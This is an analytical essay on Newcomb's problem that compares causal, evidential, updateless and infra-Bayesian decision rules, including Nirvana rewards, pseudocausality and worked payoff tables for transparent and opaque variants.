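In problems like Dai's urn, the divisor is the same for every plan, so dividing does not change their ranking. In Transparent Newcomb, the divisor depends on the policy, so dividing can change the ranking.

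An agent can keep one-boxing by leaving out the division and adding back what each policy earns when the box is empty. This adds $250 for F1E2 and $750 for F2E2, which brings the totals back to $750,250 and $251,000. An updateless agent does this in effect. The update rule of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that judge their options by the worst case, also keeps the value of the unseen branch.

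When the agent updated on predictors alone, assuming that it would one-box led it to one-box, because it valued two-boxing partly as though the box were empty. With joint states, the same posterior assigns probability 2/3 to "accurate, full" and 1/3 to "always-fill, full". Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 in each state, so the assumption no longer leads to one-boxing. A small error rate could bring one-boxing back in the earlier calculation, but it has no effect in this one.

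The division gives correct beliefs, since an agent that sees a million dollars should be certain that the box is full. The dispute is over whether an agent choosing a policy should also take into account how likely it was to see the money under each policy.

### Two joint distributions, or one

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue something close to the view that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is simply about weights. They describe two reasoners, Fearful and Realist, who build the joint probability of the choice and the prediction in different ways. Fearful thinks the predictor fixes how the prediction depends on the choice, and the agent sets the probability of each choice. Realist thinks the predictor fixes the probability of each prediction, and the agent chooses independently of the prediction.

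A longer version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, writes out both expected values term by term, using the same four payoffs. Fearful's weight on winning $1,001,000 includes the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing given that the agent takes both boxes, while Realist's includes the unconditional probability that the predictor expects one-boxing. Fearful therefore takes one box and Realist takes two.

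Wolpert and Benford then prove that the two pictures cannot both hold. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, above one half, whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent takes one box with probability z. If the choice is independent of the prediction, the odds of one-boxing must be the same after either prediction:

αz / ((1 − α)(1 − z)) = (1 − α)z / (α(1 − z))

This requires α² = (1 − α)², so α must be one half unless z is 0 or 1. With α = 0.99 and z = 0.5, for example, the agent takes one box 99 per cent of the time when the predictor expects it and 1 per cent of the time when the predictor doesn't. They conclude that Newcomb's question is badly posed and has a single correct answer once someone specifies which picture applies. On their account, expected utility and dominance never conflict, because each reasoner maximises expected utility in a different game.

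They also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. The contradiction does arise for any α above one half, but the choice still depends on accuracy. Fearful should take one box only if α exceeds 0.5005, and the longer version includes the condition that the predictor must be accurate enough.

Neal objects that Realist's picture leaves out the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer doesn't need that picture. In the example with α = 0.99 and z = 0.5, a causal agent can accept Fearful's joint distribution and agree that the predictor will be right 99 per cent of the time. It values both acts using the overall probability of a full box, 0.5, because neither act can change the contents. The evidential agent uses 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, from the same distribution. Wolpert and Benford are right that the two arguments use different weights,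 but the two sides need not disagree about how choices and predictions are related.

Their analysis also leaves out time. They point out that nothing in it would change if the "prediction" came after the choice, or even if the predictor watched the agent choose. They treat this as a helpful clarification, since Realist would then have to believe that the agent can hide its choice completely. A causal theorist will think the analysis is missing something. If the predictor fills the box after watching, taking one box causes the million to be there, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

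### Bayesian agents with a hidden state

The same three sources of weights appear in work on artificial agents that act over several steps. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider a Bayesian agent in an environment with a hidden state that can affect both the agent's actions and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the box state. They define one causal and two evidential agents, and show that all three predict the next observation by summing over hidden states. The causal agent weights each state by its probability given the past. The "action-evidential" agent also conditions on its next act, and the "policy-evidential" agent on its whole remaining policy. There is no separate policy-causal agent because it would have the same beliefs as the causal agent, since intervening on future acts gives no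 evidence about the hidden state.

They worked out what each agent does when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and a full box and an empty box are equally likely at the outset:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Agent may look first | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, two boxes |
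| Agent may sign a contract before the prediction | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |

The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing is worth $700,000 to the causal agent and refusing is worth $501,000, so it signs. (Their worked example of the opaque box gives the causal value of two-boxing as $500,500, but the terms add up to $501,000, the figure they use elsewhere.)

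The policy-evidential agent differs from the agent that averages over predictors, though the two sound alike. A plan to look and then take one box whatever it sees has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, and no other plan has a higher one. But Everitt and colleagues also require an agent's policy to be time-consistent, meaning that the agent must still prefer it at every later step. After the agent sees a full box, the values are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking two, so the plan fails this requirement. The agent benefits from conditioning on its policy while planning, but loses that benefit when it observes the box, through the division described above, so it refuses to look.

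The two approaches also give F1E2 different values, $500,500 for Everitt and colleagues and $990,010 under the full-box rule with a 1 per cent error rate. Everitt and colleagues' predictor tries to match the act that the agent actually performs. An agent with F1E2 matches the prediction whether the box is full or empty, so conditioning on F1E2 leaves the chance of a full box at 0.5, an ambiguity that the full-box rule removes.

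Another of their examples shows the risk of treating a policy as evidence. An agent has an even chance of carrying a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Seeing a doctor cures the infection but reduces utility by 4, while an untreated infection reduces it by 10. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it would add 1 unit. The action-evidential agent sees the doctor, because it would lose 4 by going and expects to lose about 4.3 by staying home. The policy-evidential agent stays home, where it expects to lose only about 3.5, because it plans not to pet any kitten it meets and takes this plan as a sign that it is healthy. An agent that kept the chance of infection at one half would expect to lose at least 4.4 by staying home, and would see the doctor. An agent can therefore let a predictor respond to its policy without treating the policy as evidence about everything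 else.

Everitt and colleagues show that the causal agent's choice can change when a modeller merges the hidden states into one and treats the remaining uncertainty as chance within the environment, even if every probability the agent can observe stays the same. In the merged model of Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box look like a chance event that follows the act, so the causal agent now takes one box, while the evidential agents choose as before. They call it an open question how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance.

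### The case for holding the weights fixed

Causal theorists reply that the modeller is not entitled to treat the contents of the box as settled after the act, because the money either was or was not already in the box when the agent began to deliberate.

Sjölander writes this order into a set of structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes. The prediction Y depends on background factors such as age and education, and on the agent's decision theory. The act A depends on those factors, on the decision theory and on the agent's beliefs. Utility is

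U = KA + M(1 − Y)

where A and Y are 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. Y comes before A in time, so A does not appear in the equation for Y. An intervention that sets A to 1 therefore adds K and changes nothing else, for every agent in the population. Unlike the Realist, the causal agent here doesn't have to deny that A and Y are correlated, since they share causes.

Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the back of the opaque box. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the agent knows the friend would recommend taking both boxes whether or not the million was there. Ignoring advice that a better-informed friend would certainly give is hard to justify. The argument also applies when the agent is uncertain about the predictor, because neither the friend nor the agent needs to know whether the predictor is accurate, generous or mean.

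Neal defends the same conclusion with a medical case, the smoking lesion. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, yet almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, since abstaining cannot remove the lesion. Evidential theorists can usually agree, arguing that the lesion works through a desire to smoke, and that once a person has noticed the desire, smoking is no further evidence of cancer. Neal therefore changes the case so that everyone has the desire and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Smoking is then evidence of cancer even after the person has noticed the desire, and he thinks that the person should still smoke.

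Neal then describes a realistic predictor of the same kind. A town has Norwegian and Italian settlers who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else, and a predictor reaches 80 per cent accuracy from records such as, perhaps, church membership lists or bowling scores. An agent reaching for both boxes expects the large one to be empty. But Neal thinks that if the agent knew which influences linked its choice to the prediction, it would clearly take both, just as the smoker smokes. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent that prefers one option in every possible state should also prefer it without knowing the state. So if the agent would take both boxes under every possible set of influences, it should take both without knowing which set is real. The psychologists Shafir and Tversky found that people often violate this principle when they are uncertain, and Neal suspects that many one-boxers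 violate it too.

In an example of Pollock's, a test costing $500 would reveal a gene that determines both the agent's inclination and the prediction. Pollock holds that the agent would take both boxes after either result, and so should take both without paying for the test. Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because its act is a symptom of the box's contents only before the test. That reply is consistent, but it means that the agent would pay to avoid free information. An agent with fixed weights would never do so, and neither would one that computes its weights from its policy, at least with the three predictors used here. Looking into the box is worth $250 to an agent that averages over these predictors, because it can then take the extra K when an always-empty predictor has left nothing.

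These cases support less than they seem to. A predictor that consults only church membership puts the same thing in the box whatever policy the agent adopts, unless the agent changes church. If that hypothesis is written in the most natural way, q does not vary with the policy, so averaging over predictors also favours taking both boxes. The dispute remains only for predictors that respond to how the agent decides. The comparison with a lesion is weaker for those predictors, because changing how a person decides could not change their lesion.

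Some philosophers reject the causal reasoning even for a single act. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that an aim can justify an act only if someone can state that aim, or a further aim that follows from it, without saying what would have happened otherwise. An agent that has decided to take both boxes expects an empty large box and $1,000. It cannot say that it aims to get the most money, because it believes that one-boxers get more. It can say only that it aims to get more than it would have got by taking one box. The essay describes a negotiator who wants only to make more than a rival would have made, which he estimates at $1 million. He can therefore aim simply to make more than $1 million, but this aim gives him no reason to prefer a $3 million deal to a $2 million one.

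A causal theorist can reject the principle, since comparing what would happen under each option looks like a fair description of choosing. The argument also doesn't apply to the transparent version. An agent that sees the million can aim to leave with $1,001,000 and can state this aim without mentioning what would have happened otherwise.

Sjölander's model also shows when the case for fixed weights no longer applies. He asks which decision theory a policy-maker should promote to raise average utility. He proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory when agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects utility only through their acts. The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the decision theory may affect the prediction directly. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the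 population switches from evidential to causal decision theory. Causal decision theory does better only if Δ is below K/M, or 0.001. In the three-predictor mixture with an opaque box, Δ is 0.5 if the accurate predictor responds to the decision theory, and evidential agents earn $499,000 more on average.

Under the same equations, two-boxing is therefore better if one intervenes on the act, and one-boxing is better if one intervenes on the decision theory. Neither result refutes the other. The dominance argument is sound for an agent choosing an act with everything earlier held fixed, but it doesn't show that acts are the only thing an agent can evaluate.

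### When the agent might be the simulation

A causal agent can one-box while keeping fixed weights if it considers more joint states. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent deliberating about the boxes may then be the simulation, in which case its act causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study the limits of this idea.

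In the opaque problem with an accurate predictor, let c be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. Taking one box gains M if the agent is the simulation and loses K if it is not. One-boxing is better when cM > (1 − c)K, that is, when c exceeds K/(M + K), or 1 in 1,001. With a credence of one half, one-boxing is better by $499,500. The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about the money that the real one receives.

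Their example of a 75 per cent accurate predictor has the same structure as the mixture of three predictors. The predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and follows the result, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box. The agent deliberates once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and philosophers disagree about what credences it should have. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half, which makes c equal to 1/4. "Thirders" count expected instances of the agent, of which one in three is a simulation, so c is 1/3. The expected payoff of one-boxing is higher than that of two-boxing by $249,250 for halfers and by about $332,667 for thirders.

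Only thirding reproduces the threshold that averaging over predictors gave for the opaque box. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability *a*, the expected number of simulated instances per real one is *a*. Thirders therefore take one box when *aM* > *K*, which requires *a* to exceed 0.001. Halfers need *a* to exceed about 0.002. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Piccione and Rubinstein: when every dependence runs through exact copies of the agent, the policy that is best in advance is compatible with causal decision theory and a generalised form of thirding.

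In the paper's main setting, the agent's policy cannot depend on what it observes, but the calculation extends to the transparent box. Under the full-box rule, the predictor must simulate the agent looking at a full box, so seeing a million dollars doesn't prove that the money is real. Suppose the agent has credence c that it is the simulation, and expects its other instance to take one box on seeing it full. If it is the simulation, taking one box means that the real agent gets M instead of K, a gain of M − K. If it is real, taking one box costs K. One-boxing is better when c(M − K) > (1 − c)K, which simplifies to c > K/M, or 0.001.

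With the usual weights, an expected 0.5 simulated agents and 0.75 real agents see a full box, so a thirder's credence in being the simulation is 0.4, and one-boxing is better by $399,000. In general, the agent takes one box when the ratio of the weight on the accurate predictor to the weight on always-fill exceeds 1/998. If it expects its other instance to take both boxes, the threshold is 1/1,000. Averaging over predictors gave a threshold of 1/999. The thresholds differ slightly because the causal agent holds the other instance's act fixed while it chooses its own.

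The approach works when the predictor's behaviour changes continuously with the agent's probability of taking one box. Cooper and colleagues show that some dependences correspond exactly to a finite number of simulations, and that a sequence of such models can approximate any continuous dependence. If the dependence jumps, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes the causal agent's choice agree with the best policy. Nozick's original version has such a jump, because his predictor leaves the box empty if the agent chooses at random. No finite number of simulations can distinguish an agent certain to take one box from one that nearly always does.

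A more basic limit is that many predictors don't simulate anyone. An agent that knows its predictor relies on bowling scores has no obvious reason to think it is in a simulation, and with c at zero the causal agent takes both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway, because anything certain to act exactly as it does should count as a copy of it. But a prediction from bowling scores that is right 80 per cent of the time doesn't meet that standard.

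## Minimising over a set of hypotheses instead of averaging

Averaging requires weights. The examples so far gave the accurate predictor 0.5 and the two inattentive ones 0.25 each, but nothing in Newcomb's problem supplies those numbers, and an agent meeting a strange predictor for the first time may have no grounds for choosing any. It can keep a credal set instead, and judge each policy by the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it:

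V(π) = min E_P(U | π), over all P in C

Here C is the credal set, and E_P(U | π) is the expected payoff of policy π if P is the right distribution. The agent picks the policy with the highest V, a rule economists call maximin expected utility. The minimum always occurs at one of the corners of the set, so if the agent puts the chance of a full box between 0.3 and 0.7, it only has to check 0.3 and 0.7.

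Someone can use sets of probabilities to represent beliefs without accepting the rule of minimising over them, and the two ideas have separate histories. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the sets to Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991). The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for the rule, which picks the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest.

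An example with two urns shows why anyone would want either. One urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown ratio. According to the *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019), Keynes discussed the case in 1921, and economists associate it with Daniel Ellsberg's work of 1961. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this preference, because white and black would each have to be less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn. A credal set explains it if people compare the bets by their lowest expected values. If the chance of white in the unknown urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet that pays $100 on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30, against $50 for the known urn.

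Aryal and colleagues apply the rule to a gambling machine with two arms. Arm 1 pays out with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities every round, so past rounds are no guide to later ones. The minimising agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 a round. It does so even when arm 1 keeps paying better, and Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. A Bayesian agent might pull either arm, depending on its prior, though they acknowledge that a uniform prior would also favour arm 2.

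### Evidence can reverse the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. An agent that does this may abandon a plan it made earlier, as Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, explained in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $300. If it isn't, the agent guesses red or black and wins $300 for a correct guess.

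Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to guess red, it wins on red or yellow. The chance of that could be as low as 1/3, if the urn has no yellow balls, so the plan's lowest value is $100. If it plans to guess black, it wins on black or yellow. There are exactly 60 such balls whatever the ratio, so this plan is worth $200, and the agent chooses it.

It then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution separately. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Guessing red has a lowest value of $100 and guessing black has a lowest value of $0, so the agent guesses red.

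Guessing black was a hedge, because if there were few black balls there would be many yellow ones, and the agent would win on those. Once it discards the yellow branch, it no longer counts the winnings that made guessing black safe. This problem has nothing to do with predictors, since the agent's plan doesn't affect which ball comes out. An agent could avoid the reversal by choosing a whole policy in advance and following it, as Kosoy points out, but then it would have no way to update.

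### Minimising over the state of the box

An agent that minimises must also decide what its probabilities are about. Suppose they concern only whether the large box is full. If the agent knows nothing about that, its credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. The worst case for either act is that the large box is empty. One-boxing then pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

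More information about the box doesn't change this. If the chance of a full box is at least p, the worst-case value is pM for one-boxing and pM + K for two-boxing. The difference is K for every p, as it was for an agent that averaged with fixed weights. In the transparent version, an agent that sees a full box has no uncertainty left to minimise over, and it again takes both boxes.

The result changes if the agent judges each policy by the least it would earn under any predictor hypothesis in the set. If the set contains only the accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes one box, although with a single hypothesis there is nothing to minimise over. As with averaging, the choice depends on whether the contents of the box may vary with the policy.

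### One environment for each prediction

Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for agents that learn by acting. The hypotheses such agents consider are usually environments. An environment gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of acts and earlier observations. The hypothesis "the predictor will foresee whatever policy I have" doesn't have this form, because it refers to the agent's policy as well as its acts.

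The agent can't avoid this by modelling the predictor in detail. It has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself, and a predictor that can simulate the agent is too complex to be one of them. Kosoy therefore treats prediction as a special case of non-realizability, the learning theorists' term for the problem that the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider.

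Credal sets help because they can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is zero" corresponds to the set of all distributions under which that is true, with no constraint on the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian agent that averaged over the set would assign definite probabilities to the odd bits too, perhaps with no good reason for any of them. An infra-Bayesian agent can still average where it has grounds to. It puts prior weights on such hypotheses and takes the minimum within each one.

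In Newcomb's problem, the agent's set contains one environment with a hard-coded prediction for each policy the agent might have. In each, the predictor has already predicted that policy and filled the box or left it empty accordingly. None of these environments depends on the agent's real policy, so all of them have the permitted form. The agent leaves the prediction open by giving the environments no weights.

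For the opaque box there are two such environments, one where the box is full and one where it is empty. This gives the original payoff table and the original answer, with a worst case of $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. But the $0 occurs only when the predictor mistakes a one-boxer for a two-boxer, which a perfect predictor never does. The agent needs some way to stop this case from counting as the worst one.

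Kosoy and Appel's solution is to suppose that the agent receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, whenever its act contradicts the prediction. This changes the table to:

| Policy | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An infinite value is never the lowest in its row, so the minimum for each policy comes from the environment where the prediction was right, and the agent takes one box. Kosoy points out that the supposition, though it sounds absurd, conflicts with nothing the agent will ever observe, because the predictor is never wrong.

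In the opaque problem, any reward above $1,000 would make one-boxing win. According to *belief functions and decision theory*, one of the posts that set out the theory, an infinite reward is useful when the agent has only a small chance of proving a prediction wrong, or must wait a long time to do so. Suppose the predictor mistakes a one-boxer for a two-boxer and leaves it with $1,000, except that one time in 1,000 the agent can contradict the prediction. The reward for a contradiction would have to be about $999 million for this environment to look no worse than the correct one, which pays $1,000,000. An infinite reward works for any chance above zero.

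The theory can also be stated without the infinite reward. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel later described a contradiction as a point at which the set of possible continuations is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an impossible event appears in the calculation as an infinite reward.

Another version removes the probability of contradictory outcomes. It measures outcomes by how much the agent loses, so the worst case is the highest expected loss, and it lets the probabilities in an environment add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability that a contradiction has occurred, and it adds nothing to the loss. Suppose loss is the shortfall from the best payoff, $1,001,000. If the prediction is wrong, no probability remains and the loss is 0 for either choice. If the prediction is right, one-boxing loses $1,000 and two-boxing loses $1,000,000. These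 are the highest losses for each choice, so the agent takes one box. A contradiction here counts as equal to the best ordinary payoff, whereas Nirvana counts as better than anything, so in a single round missing probability gives less protection against mistakes that the agent can rarely expose.

### A tie under the full-box rule

In the transparent version, the agent has four policies, so it needs four hard-coded predictions. Under the full-box rule, the box is full if the prediction was F1E1 or F1E2, and empty otherwise. The agent receives the infinite reward if its act differs from the one predicted for what it sees.

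| Policy | Predicted F1E1 or F1E2 | Predicted F2E1 | Predicted F2E2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1E1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| F1E2 | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| F2E1 | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| F2E2 | ∞ | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

F1E2 and F2E2 tie at $1,000. F1E2 would earn a million dollars with an accurate predictor, but the agent values it at $1,000 because of the environment in which the predictor wrongly predicts F2E2 and leaves the box empty. Under either policy, the agent takes both boxes when it sees an empty box, so its act matches the prediction. The policies differ only in what the agent does with a full box, which it never sees in this environment. It therefore can't show that the predictor was wrong, and so it doesn't get the infinite reward.

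The tie leaves the agent with no reason to prefer either one-boxing or two-boxing on a full box, which is a poor result when one policy would earn $999,000 more than the other. Removing probability instead of adding a reward doesn't help, because no contradiction occurs, so there is no probability to remove.

The tie depends partly on the agent's pessimism. An optimistic agent could give contradictions a value of minus infinity and judge each policy by its highest value. It would one-box in the opaque problem, and under the full-box rule it would value F1E2 at $1,000,000 and F2E2 at $1,000. But it would go wrong under the empty-box rule, where it would value F2E2 at $1,001,000 although an accurate predictor would leave it with $1,000. The advantage of pessimism is that if the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least the value it calculated. Here, the pessimistic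 agent values F1E2 at $1,000 and receives $1,000,000.

### Pseudocausality

Kosoy and Appel call the condition that this problem violates pseudocausality. A decision problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy that no worse policy can imitate in everything it actually does. More exactly, for a policy π, let S(π) be the set of histories that can happen with positive probability when the agent has policy π and the predictor foresees it. A history here is a sequence of observations and acts. Let C(π*) be the set of all histories in which every act is the one π* prescribes, whatever the observations. The problem is pseudocausal if there is an optimal policy π* such that

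if S(π) is contained in C(π*), then π is also optimal

for every policy π.

With an opaque box and a perfect predictor, the only optimal policy is to take one box. A two-boxer's history contains an act that this policy never prescribes, so the history is outside C(π*) and the condition holds.

Under the full-box rule, F1E1 and F1E2 are both optimal against an accurate predictor, and each earns $1,000,000. F1E2 fails the condition for pseudocausality because of F2E2. An agent with F2E2 has only one possible history, in which it sees an empty box and takes both boxes. F1E2 prescribes the same act for an empty box, so this history belongs to C(F1E2), but F2E2 earns only $1,000. F1E1 fails because of F2E1. An agent with F2E1 sees an empty box and takes only that box, as F1E1 prescribes, and earns nothing. Since neither optimal policy meets the condition, the problem is not pseudocausal.

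Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares compared with the transparent problem, isn't pseudocausal either. If the driver wrongly predicts that the traveller won't pay, she leaves him in the desert, where he can't prove that he would have paid.

Kosoy suggested to Filan that pseudocausality might be a reasonable test of whether a decision problem is fair. Everyone agrees that some problems are unfair, since someone can always invent a predictor that punishes a particular kind of agent. As Kosoy describes it, Yudkowsky proposed that in a fair problem the outcome should depend on what the agent does and not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Under pseudocausality, a problem can also punish an agent for what it would do in other circumstances, provided those circumstances have some chance of arising. The full-box rule punishes F2E2 for what it would do with a full box, which a perfect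 predictor never lets it see.

Kosoy was not sure that this is the right test of fairness, and there is a reason to doubt it. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent with F2E2 sometimes sees a full box, and the problem becomes pseudocausal. It would be strange if a problem were fair when the predictor erred once in a million rounds but unfair when it never erred. The condition seems to describe which problems the method can handle better than it describes which problems are fair.

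Kosoy mentions two ways round the difficulty and considers both "a little hacky". One is to give impossible observations an infinitesimal probability, which greatly complicates the mathematics. The other is to have the agent randomise its acts slightly.

A third option is to drop the requirement that hypotheses take the form of environments. The theory also allows what *belief functions and decision theory* calls a belief function, which assigns each policy its own set of possible outcomes. An accurate predictor is easy to express as a belief function that assigns $1,000,000 to F1E2 and $1,000 to F2E2, so there is no tie. The difficulty therefore comes from translating the problem into environments that don't refer to the policy. That translation is worth attempting because environments are a much narrower class of hypotheses, so it is easier to design practical learning algorithms for them.

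### Carrying forward the value of unseen branches

Hard-coded predictions don't solve the problem of the urn, where the agent changed its guess after learning that the ball wasn't yellow. For that, infra-Bayesianism has a different update rule. It replaces each distribution in the set with a pair (λμ, b), made up of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b. As Aryal and colleagues explain, the value of a payoff function f under such a pair is

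λE_μ(f) + b

Before any evidence arrives, λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is the ordinary expected value. When the agent makes an observation, it removes the histories that the observation rules out. It doesn't divide by the probability that remains, and it adds to the offset whatever the removed histories were worth:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, so μL is μ restricted to the histories that fit. The function g gives the payoff of each history, and μ((1 − L)g) is the expected payoff from the histories that the agent has ruled out. To update, the agent therefore needs to know its payoffs and what it would have done in those histories, whereas a Bayesian agent can update its beliefs about an urn without knowing either.

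The following table applies the rule to the urn after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. It uses the two extreme cases, in which the 60 uncertain balls are all yellow or all black. The values are in dollars.

| Guess | The 60 balls | Value if not yellow | Offset from yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | All yellow | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Red | All black | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black | All yellow | 0 | 200 | 200 |
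| Black | All black | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The lowest totals are $100 for red and $200 for black, the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. Without the offsets, the lowest values would be $100 for red and $0 for black, and the agent would change its guess.

An ordinary Bayesian doesn't need offsets in this example, because it has a single distribution and would add the same offset to both guesses, which wouldn't change their order. An agent with a set of distributions has a different offset for each one, and dropping them can change which distribution is the worst. Suppose one distribution gives the observation a probability of 50 per cent, another gives it 1 per cent, and the agent would earn $100 whatever happened. Without offsets or division, the probability-weighted earnings are $50 and $1, so the second distribution is the worst only because it made the observation less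 likely. Adding the offsets brings both back to $100.

In Transparent Newcomb, the offset can matter even to an agent with ordinary prior weights, because what the agent sees depends on its policy. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a full box in view, the surviving histories are worth $750,000 for F1E2 and $250,250 for F2E2. These are the same figures a Bayesian agent has before it divides by the probability of seeing a full box. Adding the offsets of $250 and $750 gives $750,250 and $251,000, which are the policies' values before the agent looked, so the agent takes one box.

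The agent may still want to normalise, so that its scale factors don't shrink towards zero as observations accumulate. Aryal and colleagues require that, after the update, a payoff of 0 in every history has a value of 0 and a payoff of 1 in every history has a value of 1. To achieve this, the agent subtracts one number from all its values and divides the results by another, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

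But if the agent normalises each policy separately, it loses everything the update preserved. It subtracts each policy's own offset and divides by that policy's chance of a full box, which is 0.75 for one-boxing and 0.25 for two-boxing. It then compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, as it did when updating over joint states, and takes both boxes. If it only dropped the offsets, it would compare $750,000 with $250,250 and take one box, so in this problem the separate division changes the choice. In the urn, dropping the offsets was enough to reverse the choice.

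The rule in *belief functions and decision theory* uses the same divisor for all policies that differ only in what they do after the observation, because its rescaling term is a maximum over those policies. With the numbers above, the agent subtracts $250 from both totals and divides both by 0.75, which gives $1,000,000 for F1E2 and about $334,333 for F2E2.

The second figure seemed odd when a Bayesian agent reached it by updating only its weights on the predictors. The infra-Bayesian agent reaches the same figure even though it knows the box is full. It includes the possibility of an empty box in its calculation because two-boxers would usually have found one.

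This makes the agent consistent over time, but it won't persuade a causal theorist. The update rule assumes that the agent cares what a two-boxer would have found and gives no reason why it should.

### The comparison with evidential decision theory

One objection to the Nirvana trick is that, in Newcomb's problem, it merely restates evidential reasoning. An evidential agent that is certain the predictor never errs gives zero credence to cases where its act differs from the prediction, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns those cases infinite value, which removes them from the minimum, and then makes the same comparison.

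Defenders of the method accept this for the opaque box but reply that the two theories differ when the agent observes something before it acts. An evidential agent conditions on the observation and stops counting the branches the observation rules out, while an infra-Bayesian agent keeps their value in the offset. In transparent Newcomb with the three weighted predictors, for example, the evidential agent takes both boxes after seeing a full box, and the infra-Bayesian agent with a shared divisor takes one.

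The reply succeeds, but the difference it describes comes from the update rule and from letting the box depend on the policy. An updateless agent that averages over predictors also takes one box here, without using an infinite reward or a minimum. The Nirvana trick lets a learning agent represent a predictor using only hypotheses that don't refer to the agent's policy. The agent also doesn't need to assign probabilities to its own acts, which an evidential agent must do before it can condition on them.

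Aryal and colleagues make the stronger claim that their agent chooses correctly for the correct reason, while an evidential agent takes one box "for a different reason" and misrepresents the causal structure of the problem. In their test, the opaque box held $10 or nothing and the transparent box held $1. Their agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. This is the right threshold, since 1/2 + K/(2M) is 0.55 for these prizes.

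However, they gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and made the value of each policy depend directly on how often that policy takes one box. The agent therefore had nothing to learn and none of the uncertainty that minimising is meant to handle. An evidential agent, or one that averaged over predictors, would have done the same calculation and made the same choices. The experiment shows that their program computes the right answer, but it can't show that minimising justifies that answer better than the other methods do.

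## Averaging and minimising compared on the same hypotheses

We can see what minimising adds by keeping the hypotheses fixed and changing only the rule. The table below applies three rules to the accurate, always-fill and always-empty predictors, with amounts in dollars. The average uses weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A minimising agent uses the lowest payoff if its credal set contains every possible weighting of the three predictors. Regret is explained below.

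| Policy | Average | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1E1 | 750,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| F1E2 | 750,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| F2E1 | 250,250 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| F2E2 | 251,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

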